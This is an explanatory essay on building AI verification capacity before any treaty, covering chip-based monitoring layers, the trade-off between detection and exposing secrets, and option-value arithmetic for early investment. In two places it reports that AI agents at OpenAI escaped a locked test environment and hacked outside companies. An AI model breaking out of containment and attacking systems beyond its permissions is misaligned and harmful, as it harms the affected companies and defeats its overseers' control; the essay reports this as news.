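# Building AI verification capacity before a treaty exists

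## What AI verification is and why its timing is disputed

AI verification means checking whether a state or company is keeping to agreed rules about artificial intelligence, without relying on its word. The idea comes from arms control. Under the missile treaties of the late Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's weapons by satellite and sent inspectors to each other's bases. A comparable system for AI might show one government whether another had secretly trained a more powerful model than a treaty allowed.

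No treaty limiting AI development was in force in December 2026, though the United States and China had opened a dialogue on AI. People disagree about how much verification work to do before a treaty exists. Some researchers, companies and policy groups want governments to pay now for verification capacity, meaning tested equipment, inspection bodies and trained staff that would let checking start soon after a deal. They worry about lead time, the years between deciding to build a tool and being able to rely on it. Skeptics doubt that the tools would be ready in time or would still suit AI by then, and some suspect that better monitoring could make a deal harder to reach.

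### Chips, data centers and compute

Companies train and run today's leading AI systems on specialized chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. They install thousands of these chips in data centers, which supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between machines. Some of the chips' work is training, which produces or improves a model by adjusting its billions of numbers (the "weights") until it performs well. The rest is mostly inference, which means running a finished model to get outputs such as answers or computer code. The term "compute" refers both to the chips and to the work they do.

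A government that wanted to limit AI could monitor the data, algorithms, electricity or chips that go into it. Most proposals focus on chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), explains why the alternatives are worse. Algorithms and data take up so little physical space that a state could easily hide them. Electricity use is easier to detect, but electricity has so many other uses that accounting for all of it would require intrusive inspections of places like steelworks and hospitals. Large collections of AI chips fill whole buildings and are used mostly for AI.

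They are also expensive and come from few suppliers. According to an August 2026 report on automated AI research by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, one top-end server can cost several hundred thousand dollars, and a system filling a whole rack can cost more than $3 million. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and it and its competitors depend heavily on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. An inspector can count such objects and trace them from the factory.

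Locating the chips is easier than finding out what they are used for. A missile silo has one purpose, but Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy, that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. To tell these uses apart, an inspector would like to see the models, code and data, which companies and armies guard most closely. Much of the engineering in this field aims to show inspectors how the chips are being used while revealing as little else as possible.

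### Declared and undeclared use

Baker and colleagues break the inspector's task into parts, starting from a scheme that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear sites. The party under inspection, whom they call the Prover, first declares which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it has run on them. The other party, the Verifier, then has to establish that the declared use is accurately described and within the rules, and that no large undeclared use exists.

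A Prover could lie about its declared use, reporting a weather simulation when the chips were training a forbidden model. Or it could truthfully report a violation, such as releasing a model without a required safety test, and hope that nobody notices. So the Verifier must confirm both that the chips did the reported work and that this work complied. It must also look for undeclared use, which could take place on chips it already knows about or in a data center that the Prover never reported. Similarly, a tax inspector checks the return and then looks for bank accounts missing from it. If every declared use complies and there is no undeclared use, then every use complies.

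A Prover that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected, so the chance of catching it is roughly that of the weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch a false report nine times in ten but a hidden data center only two times in ten. The Prover would then hide a data center, and inspectors would have about a two in ten chance of catching it.

"Large" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months, roughly the scale at which companies develop leading models. Baker and colleagues set the threshold high partly to keep inspectors away from small computing clusters and people's own machines. They admit that a frontier model might still do serious harm while running at a smaller scale.

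There are six proposed "layers" of verification. Each is a family of methods that could in principle do all the checking alone, so several used together would compensate for one another's failures.

1. On-chip security features: functions built into AI chips that record traces of what the chips run.
2. Network taps: devices, vetted by both sides, that intercept the data passing between chips.
3. Analog sensors: instruments such as power meters that help show whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity.
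4. Whistleblower programs: safe channels and incentives for staff to report violations.
5. Interviews: questioning of the people who build and run AI systems.
6. National intelligence: spying through human sources, intercepted signals and hacking.

The three methods that rely on people need little new technology, and states could set them up fairly quickly. It is unclear how well they would work, since that depends largely on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The chip features, taps and sensors could give firmer evidence, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until research advances much further.

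Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) came to a similar judgment in *Verification for International AI Governance*. For several kinds of agreement, they assessed whether states could verify compliance today and whether they could after five years of serious effort. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after those five years. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, the prospects improved only from "very limited" to "limited". The fact that two teams reached similar judgments is some evidence for them, though the teams are not wholly independent because Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is an author of both reports.

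Nobody has yet written the rules that the verification tools are supposed to check. Baker and colleagues think this matters less than it seems, because whatever the rule, the Verifier must first identify which models, data and code went into the work, and equipment that can do that will serve many possible treaties. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written by hardware engineers, is more guarded. It says that some of the tools could check several rules but others suit only one, and it asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most. One candidate is the claim that a given set of chips is doing only inference and no training.

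### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signatures on the first day, and by August the Institute for Progress put it above 1,300. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety work at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

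The signers say the leading companies believe they could be close to automated AI research, in which AI systems do most or all of the work of developing their successors. They argue that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society might want to buy time. But they say each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. Their one request is therefore that the US government back an international project to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated.

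Pacing here means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, without necessarily stopping it. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since discussed building pacing tools with the White House (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026).

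That September, Amodei (2026) went further than the text he had signed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps, though he did not insist on taking them strictly in order. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. For the last step, he warned that compliance would be difficult to verify.

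The statement is strongest as evidence of what people close to the technology fear and how many of them would accept a slowdown that applied to everyone. It is much weaker evidence on whether such a slowdown is feasible. The Institute for Progress observes that the signers gave no specific justification for their claims and worded the request broadly enough to cover many policies. The signers also have an interest in the outcome, since a company loses less from a slowdown that binds every company than from one it undertakes alone. The word "verification" does not appear in the statement, but verification is still relevant because a company or country that will slow down only if its rivals do needs some way of knowing that they have. The Institute for Progress argues that, without better tools, governments that wanted a reliable deal today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections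 or shut data centers down, which would turn pacing into a pause.

### The case for building early, in five premises

Verification work is urgent partly because international agreements tend to follow crises. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001 each led to deep and relatively quick international cooperation, in the first case between bitter rivals. A comparable shock from AI could create a limited period in which governments are willing to make a deal. How many verification options they have, and how well proven those options are, will depend on what engineers have built and tested by then. According to the Institute for Progress, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. The verification field is still tiny, and five years of serious effort starting in mid-2025 would end in 2030.

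The Institute for Progress makes the fullest case for acting now. Its argument rests on five premises, each of them disputed.

1. Verification widens the range of deals that rivals can accept. Harack and colleagues hold that it can turn deadlock into compromise, as new ways of checking missiles helped to do before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Daley replies that no amount of checking will create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

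2. Preparing early is worth the cost. The Institute for Progress favors measures that are cheap, or useful for other reasons, even if the feared risks never arrive. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, question the order of work more than its price, and suggest that it may be better to start with American rules at home and extend them abroad later.

3. The tools can be ready in time. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects a robust system to need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. The Institute for Progress itself concedes that companies or governments may seek a deal before the more targeted tools exist, in which case intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the checking.

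4. Tools built now will fit later AI. Harack and colleagues expect chips to remain central however methods change, because AI cannot run without hardware. Daley accepts training compute as something to monitor in the near term but not as a permanent proxy for what AI can do, since models can gain new abilities from extra computing at the inference stage.

5. Building the tools does no harm that offsets the benefit. Amodo's engineers think that good design can confine a check to a few agreed claims and keep model weights, customer data and the rest hidden. Daley answers that the same analysis that catches a violation also makes for better spying, so a technically stronger monitor can leave states with less room to agree.

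Daley wants joint technical testing to begin before governments harden their negotiating positions, although he appears three times among the doubters of early work. He disagrees with people who would design the sensor first and leave the politics for later.

Some of the premises matter more than others. If verification cannot widen the range of deals, the other four hardly matter, because better instruments are of little use to parties who want no agreement. The premise about cost can tolerate much more doubt, since verification capacity can be worth paying for even if it will probably never be used. Speed and fit are harder to satisfy together. A team in a hurry will build for today's chips and training methods, and risks finding that the important work has moved to others. Waiting to see how AI develops may produce something better suited to it, but only after the chance for an agreement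 has passed.

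## How verification widens the range of deals rivals can accept

The argument for the first premise comes from the study of war. Fighting destroys lives and money whoever wins, so two governments that could foresee the result would do better to settle on it without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) offers reasons why they sometimes fight anyway. These reasons also help explain why two governments might both prefer restraint to an AI race and still fail to agree on it.

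### Why rivals miss deals that both would prefer

Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side ($50 less $20), and neither should accept less than that. Any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than fighting, and these splits make up the bargaining range. If the deal has to last, the range also excludes any split that one side would accept and then break.

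An AI race resembles this war if both governments see it as costly, in money and in the chance that hurried development ends in a disaster for everyone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers with illustrative numbers. Each country gains 1.5 units by pausing together with its rival, of which 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. A government that dismissed the risk would count only the 0.6, and might see no gain from pausing after subtracting the income and military strength that AI brings.

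Even when a bargaining range exists, states can fail to find it because each knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each has reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and had based its plans on it. According to Fearon, Japan could hardly have corrected the Russians' overconfidence without revealing how it planned to win, which would have made winning less likely.

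States may also know each other's strength and still be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. In the $100 dispute, suppose that whoever attacks first wins 60 percent of the time. A surprise attack is now worth $40, so each side must receive at least $40 to leave the other alone, and only splits between $40 and $60 are safe. If the first attacker wins more than 70 percent of the time, no split is safe, even though both sides would still be better off at peace.

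A government may prefer mutual restraint to racing and still refuse to sign a treaty, because its rival could sign too and then continue development in a hidden data center. Verification makes such cheating less attractive, but only if it detects violations quickly. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) ask for warning that is "early and reliable", meaning that inspectors would very probably catch a violation before the violator had gained a meaningful advantage.

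### Access that proves compliance also exposes secrets

A government that let inspectors go anywhere at any time could prove to its rival that it was not arming, so fear of cheating alone need not prevent a deal. In the formal model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), two states can always make a deal if monitoring reveals nothing except compliance, however tempting it is to cheat and whatever the states' ambitions are. Yet arms control has been rare throughout history, and Coe and Vaynman think the main reason is that inspectors also see things other than compliance.

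A deal must meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, the inspecting side must see enough that the other side would not gain from cheating. Under the security requirement, the inspecting side must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Sometimes a range of access levels meets both requirements, but sometimes the least access that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely give.

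After the Gulf War, Iraq's Special Security Office had the job of hiding the country's weapons programs, so inspectors needed to visit its buildings and question its staff. But the same office protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at these sites. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide.

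The trade-off can also determine which weapons a treaty covers. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They did not agree on such limits for aircraft or armies, because checking those would have required inspectors on the ground. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty, its navy minister, called the "bareness of the cupboard" (quoted in Coe and Vaynman).

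Better-designed inspections can ease the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realized it could not accept the same inspections itself. For the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, negotiators settled on narrower access to one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. Technology was only part of the change. Soviet political leaders had also concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military power.

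By Coe and Vaynman's count, the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. These cases matter, but a few arms races can account for a large share of spending without providing many independent tests, and Coe and Vaynman chose cases in which secrecy was plainly at stake. The evidence shows that exposure can prevent a deal, but it is weaker on how often exposure is the main reason deals fail.

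AI seems likely to raise the same difficulty. Daley thinks inspectors could learn about a company's training methods, and also how quickly a country can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites do national-security work. The exposure cost is what a state loses by revealing information like this, which has no bearing on whether the state is complying.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how detection and exposure work together. Suppose two rival states each end up with 3 units of value if they race, but have 12 units to divide if both hold back. A state that cheats on the deal gets 2 if the other side catches it early enough to respond, and 10 otherwise.

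Let p be the probability of timely detection. A cheater then expects 10 × (1 − p) + 2 × p, which simplifies to 10 − 8p. To keep a state honest, its share of the 12 units must be at least that large. The share must also make signing better than racing. If e is the exposure cost, a state that signs and complies keeps its share minus e, so it needs a share of at least 3 + e. (The exposure cost does not affect the choice between complying and cheating, because a state that has let the inspectors in pays it either way.)

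Each side therefore needs the larger of 10 − 8p and 3 + e. Since there are only 12 units and both sides need the same amount, a deal exists only if that amount is 6 or less.

| Chance of timely detection (p) | Exposure cost (e) | Share needed to deter cheating | Share needed to beat racing | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 8 | 4 | None |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | Only an even split, 6 each |
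| 0.75 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Each side gets between 4 and 8 |
| 0.95 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 6.5 | None |

In the first row, cheating is so attractive that the two sides would need 16 units between them. Doubling the chance of detection makes exactly one deal possible, but it is fragile because any dispute over who deserves slightly more would wreck it. When the chance of detection is 0.75, the negotiators have room to bargain.

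In the last row, there is no deal even though inspectors would almost certainly catch a cheat, because the exposure cost of letting them in is so high that each state would rather race. Once the exposure cost is above 3, no detection rate makes a deal possible. If the exposure cost stays at 1, raising detection from 0.75 to 0.95 adds no new deals, because racing is now a more attractive alternative than cheating. Verification capacity therefore has to both raise the chance of timely detection and lower the exposure cost. Improving detection alone would at some point stop helping, and could do harm if the better detector also made spying easier.

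AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a slowdown is technically possible now and that only political will is missing. It proposes placing inspectors beside the staff of AI labs and data centers, with physical access to hardware and research projects. Such inspectors might well be hard to fool, but they would see a great deal, and governments that refused them might be in the position described in the last row. In that case, the apparent lack of political will would be partly an engineering problem that less revealing equipment could help solve.

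Satellites made violations easier to detect without this drawback. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964 but the similar SALT I talks later succeeded because satellites had become good enough to watch missiles in fixed silos. This method is of limited use for AI because, as Harack and colleagues point out, states have no reliable way to learn from outside what computations a rival is running.

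Detection need not be close to certain. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from keeping the deal, 3.2 from cheating undetected, and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts the race. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, so this level of detection would reassure only a government that trusted its rival to calculate in the same way.

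The longer a pause lasts, the better the monitoring must also be. Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips while their AI research stands still, so a secret program started later would have more computing power. At the start of the pause, the country in second place would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but two years later it would need less than six. Over those two years, the chance that the same monitoring would catch a secret program in time would fall from 32 percent to about 17 percent. The countries could pay for closer monitoring, but after about 19 months, with the example's baseline numbers, it would cost more than the pause is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out a deal from the first day.

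Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the secrets it exposes, while Coe and Vaynman count the secrets and treat the money as negligible. A government would face both the expense and the exposure, so each model probably makes agreement look somewhat easier than it is. Two governments might also fail to reach a deal that both could accept, since in Gan's model mutual racing remains a stable outcome even when cooperation is possible. If each government expects the other to race, neither has a reason to hold back.

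### Narrower deals

Better tools can also change what a deal restricts. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers between the wars could in theory have banned all mechanized vehicles, civilian and military. Spies could probably have checked such a ban, because they would not have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. But every economy would have lost its vehicles, a loss far too great to accept.

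Governments with crude tools would face a similar choice over AI. If inspectors could tell only whether a data center was switched on, the only rule they could check would be a general shutdown. Suppose, in the illustration, that a shutdown reduced the value of restraint from 12 to 7 because people would lose the AI services they already use. With detection at 0.75 and an exposure cost of 1, each side still needs 4 units, so 7 falls short of the 8 they need together. A tool that could distinguish training from inference would let governments limit training alone, keep the services running and have the full 12 to divide.

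Several proposals rely on such distinctions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a deal, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computation used in a training run but preserve access to current AI applications. Inspectors would track the chips and check how their owners used them. Daley considers a milder deal in which each side declares its large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, but neither has to stop. Advance warning is less valuable than a cap, but it also requires less of governments, so those that would refuse a cap might accept it.

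Narrow deals preserve more of AI's value than broad ones, but they are usually harder to verify. Inspectors must find out what a working data center is doing, without exposing its secrets, instead of confirming that it is shut down. Narrow deals also leave the chips in place and running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines agreements based on a proposed security device that could prove how an AI chip had been used. Aarne and Petrie warn that if such an agreement collapsed, each side could immediately turn large numbers of chips to forbidden work, and the race that followed might be faster and more dangerous than the one the agreement had interrupted.

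### The leader who expects a lasting monopoly

The cases so far assume that both sides could gain from restraint. That premise is hardest to defend when one government expects to win the race and then hold a lead that nobody can challenge. Daley concedes that even his warning system would fail in this case. A country that is behind would welcome early notice of what the leader was doing, but the leader would give up part of its advantage and get nothing in return. In the illustration, a leader who expected to gain 12 units from racing would want everything that restraint has to offer, and more if there were any exposure cost, so no division would satisfy both sides even with perfect inspectors.

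In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because America's rivals want to upset the existing order while the United States wants to preserve it. Coe and Vaynman partly answer this by arguing that even a state determined to be superior should prefer to spend as little as possible getting there, so ambition alone does not prevent a deal. This is right if the deal leaves that state superior, but a pause that stopped the leader just short of a monopoly would deny it what it was racing for.

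Most leaders would presumably be less confident. Suppose that the leader expects 7 units from racing and the laggard expects 1, with a detection probability of 0.95 and a loss of 1 unit from exposure. The leader now needs 8 units to sign. The laggard needs only 2.4, the amount that keeps it from cheating. An even split fails, but any deal that gives the leader between 8 and 9.6 works. Lopsided deals would not be new in arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage as one of the three main reasons states have negotiated over weapons, along with disarmament and stability.

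Aarne and Petrie put the leader's choice into a formula. Keeping an agreement is worth 1, and racing is worth U × (1 − c) × w, where U is the value of winning, c is the chance of a catastrophe that ruins both sides, and w is the state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a state should race only if w is above 74 percent.

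They suggest that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might join. With the values just given, it would not quite join, because racing is worth 1.08 to it and the agreement is worth 1. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or if the laggard offered concessions that made the agreement more than 8 percent more valuable to it. A leader certain of winning would have to put the chance of catastrophe above one in three.

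The result depends heavily on how much the leader values winning. Aarne and Petrie chose a value of 1.5 as a compromise, but say a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it anywhere from 2 to 10. At 5, a leader certain to win would race unless it thought catastrophe at least 80 percent likely. They also say that losing to a rival is probably not as bad as a catastrophe, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than the formula implies.

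Verification changes few of these numbers. It lowers what a state can gain by signing and then cheating, but a confident leader can refuse to sign instead. Monitoring chips also cannot convince such a leader that AI is dangerous or that a monopoly would be worth less than it supposes.

Verification can help by making offers believable. If the laggard proposed a pause that froze the leader's advantage, the leader would want proof that the laggard had stopped. Gan's model includes such a pause, in which each country keeps the share of control it would have had in an open race. The leader can accept it, but the weaker country then has less to lose by cheating. When the leader's share rises from 50 to 60 percent, the deal breaks down at about month 3 instead of about month 19. A deal that favors the leader may therefore need closer monitoring than an equal one.

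The leader may also need to make promises. In Fearon's account, a declining state starts a preventive war because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. The rising state can sometimes protect itself by limiting its new strength, if others can see it doing so. A country on its way to an AI monopoly would have to consider whether a nuclear-armed rival would let it get there. Aarne and Petrie describe a "sovereignty guarantee", under which the leader continues developing AI but proves that it is not building weapons that would threaten other states. The laggard would probably prefer a guarantee that it would not fall far behind, since unforeseen technologies might later leave it helpless. Aarne and Petrie call both ideas radical and speculative.

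How often the hard case arises depends on what governments believe, and those beliefs can change. According to a Lawfare essay on the US-China race, winning might bring unassailable military dominance, but coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out. A government sure of coming first will give most weight to the prize. But it might come to want a deal if a rival caught up or a serious accident made the race look more dangerous.

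## The value of preparing before anyone wants a treaty

A government that refuses limits on AI today may want them after a serious accident, or once a rival has caught up. It would then have to rely on whatever verification tools already existed. The case for building them now rests on option value, the value of being able to do something later even if one never does it. A household buys a fire extinguisher for the same reason. But waiting is cheaper for things that are easy to get when the need arises.

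### When early spending pays

Suppose a set of verification tools costs K to build. A political window, meaning a limited period in which governments are willing to make a deal, opens with probability q. A deal made in that window is worth V and requires the tools.

Suppose verification tools cost K to build, having them ready before a window for a treaty closes is worth V, and the window opens with probability q. A government that builds early spends K whether or not the window opens, so its expected gain is qV − K. A government that waits spends K only if the window opens. If it can finish the tools before the window closes, its expected gain is q(V − K), which is higher by (1 − q)K because it never pays for tools that nobody uses. If the tools take longer to build than the window lasts, waiting yields nothing, and building early is better whenever qV is greater than K.

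Suppose K is $300 million and q is 0.1. If the lead time is too long for waiting to work, early spending pays when V is more than $3 billion. The table shows the average value of each choice if V is $10 billion.

| | Build now | Wait for the window |
|---|---|---|
| Tools can be finished inside the window | $700 million | $970 million |
| Tools take longer than the window lasts | $700 million | $0 |

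A government doesn't know in advance which row it will be in. With these figures, it should build now if it sees more than about a 28 percent chance that the tools would come too late. Even on the fairly optimistic estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready.

The $300 million figure is invented but plausible for a development program. The Institute for Progress cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a small, highly secure data center and $277–345 million for a larger one. Equipping the world's data centers would cost more. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a team that has drafted a plan for a US-China deal, estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

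However, most of that hardware could wait for a deal. If governments spent $300 million on design and testing now, and $5 billion on equipment only once a window opened, V would have to exceed $8 billion, compared with $53 billion if they bought everything now. The argument for acting early is therefore much stronger for research, testing and training than for mass production, provided factories could fill the orders before the window closed.

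A government can also spend the development money in stages. If the tools had only a 50 percent chance of working, spending the whole $300 million at once would be worthwhile only if V were above $6 billion. If the government could first spend $50 million on prototypes to find out whether the tools work, and stop if they don't, the threshold would fall to $3.5 billion.

V is hard to estimate, and it has to be net of the deal's downsides. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its proposal would give up America's technological lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Still, if AI could cause a catastrophe, V could easily exceed a few billion dollars. A deal that cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a thousand would be worth $10 billion before subtracting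 those downsides. Someone who thinks slowing AI would do more harm than good will put V below zero, and then no value of q makes the tools worth buying for the sake of a treaty.

### Crises and political windows

The calculation assumes that opportunities for a treaty arise with little warning and do not last long. Baker and colleagues expect quick cooperation based on the aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 and the attacks of September 11, 2001, when governments did move fast. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. In 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to act against the financing of terrorism 17 days after the attacks. An engineering team that started designing a monitoring system on the day of either crisis would probably not have finished by these dates.

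The test ban is a closer parallel to an AI treaty than the response to September 11, because two rivals accepted limits on their own weapons. But they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, so the crisis helped them finish something they had already begun. That is a reason to prepare early rather than expect a shock to produce an AI treaty from nothing. After September 11, governments were uniting against a third party, and they could do so without limiting their own arsenals or opening secret sites to one another.

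Two successes are also weak evidence of how often crises lead to agreement. Estimating that would require counting the crises that changed nothing or made an arms race worse. An AI accident might frighten Washington and Beijing equally, as the prospect of nuclear war frightened both sides in 1962. But if one country's AI system attacked the other's computers, the victim might decide to build a better system of its own.

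The events of 2026 show that attitudes to AI can change within weeks. In late July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies, Axios said support for a pause or pacing mechanism had reached a "historic tipping point". The Trump administration had argued that international AI governance would hobble the United States against China, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, but by September the administration was holding a dialogue with China on AI risk. The hacking was not the only cause of the change, since Anthropic had already called in June for a verifiable way to pause. A dialogue is also still some way from an opportunity to negotiate a treaty. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends talks in which each side explains how it assesses and handles particular dangers,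 and stresses that these would not be a negotiation.

### How low the odds could be

The economist Christian Catalini, quoted by The Next Web, asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. If China would not wait, q is close to zero and the tools might never be used.

Forecasters have given a treaty low but not negligible odds. In June 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 at 9 percent. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* covered a broader question, about any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, and in August 2025 its forecasters gave 16 percent for 2030 and 25 percent for 2035. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of its plan or something like it at 5–20 percent. Neither Metaculus question drew many forecasters, and Kokotajlo's team is judging its own proposal,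 so none of these numbers deserves much weight.

These forecasts also measure something slightly different from q. The chance of a deal already allows for the possibility that governments want one but cannot verify it, so the chance of a window could be higher. On the other hand, some deals that would satisfy the forecasters' questions might involve little verification and would have happened without new tools.

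A q of 0.1 is within the range of these forecasts, and it requires only about a 2 percent chance of a window each year for five years. If q were only 0.01, V would have to exceed $30 billion. Someone who thinks a deal would be worth $100 billion should pay for the tools as long as q is above 0.3 percent. But such small probabilities are very hard to judge, and a case that depended on the difference between 0.1 percent and 0.5 percent would not be convincing.

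### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI make a more sweeping case for preparation, focused on a government's ability to regulate AI within its own borders. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build up the staff, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later.

The argument for preparing early starts from four assumptions. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, might arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. Because of its military importance, it will eventually need some government oversight. And institutions to provide that oversight take years to build, because governments must recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible laws.

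From these assumptions they conclude that a government should be willing to spend almost any amount of money, work or political goodwill to keep its options open. They say that even a 5 percent chance of improving how such an important invention turns out would justify a measure many times over. The only downside they think governments should worry about is harm to innovation.

Much of this carries over to verification. Equipment and inspectors also have long lead times, and the rules they would have to check are just as uncertain. But Winter and Bullock do not extend the argument to a treaty. They call an international ban on frontier AI development a bad idea with no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and better hiring, which would be useful under a wider range of rules than most verification tools would.

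Rules that depend on predicting the technology can quickly become outdated. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on an earlier one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A sensor designed around one way of training AI could become outdated just as quickly. Engineers who know how to test sensors would remain useful for longer, so keeping options open favors spending on people and test facilities before any particular device.

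An option is worth having only if its owner can be trusted not to use it when that would do harm. Winter and Bullock consider the worry that regulators who are given new powers will use them where they aren't needed. They reply that legislatures can supervise agencies and that the measures they propose are hard to abuse. This reply is weaker for verification, because a government could use a system that tracks what every large data center is doing to control its AI companies for political reasons. In the illustration with V at $10 billion, early spending gains $700 million on average. A 7 percent chance that the tools would lead some government to make a $10 billion mistake would cancel that gain.

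### Low-regret policies

The Institute for Progress is more selective about what to fund. It proposes five criteria, and Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary by the report's own team, call the policies that meet them "low-regret". A policy should:

1. target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
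3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

Research on verification does well on cost, since governments can fund it without restricting anyone. It is less clear that verification can avoid misuse. Baker and colleagues warn that a system built without enough restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralize power. A research program can meet the fifth criterion even though the resulting system might not, so funders would need to apply the test again before anyone installed the equipment.

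To pace AI development, the Institute for Progress wants governments to specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff toward safety research or serving customers. AI might still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today.

Such a policy needs precise tools, and the Institute for Progress warns that without them, pacing could turn into a pause. On this view, a government without the tools would still act in a crisis, but crudely, so the tools are worth the difference between a targeted deal and a crude one. If a targeted deal were worth $10 billion and a general shutdown $8 billion, a 10 percent chance of improving on the shutdown would be worth $200 million, less than the $300 million the tools cost. If the shutdown did more harm than good,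 the tools would be worth more than in the original calculation.

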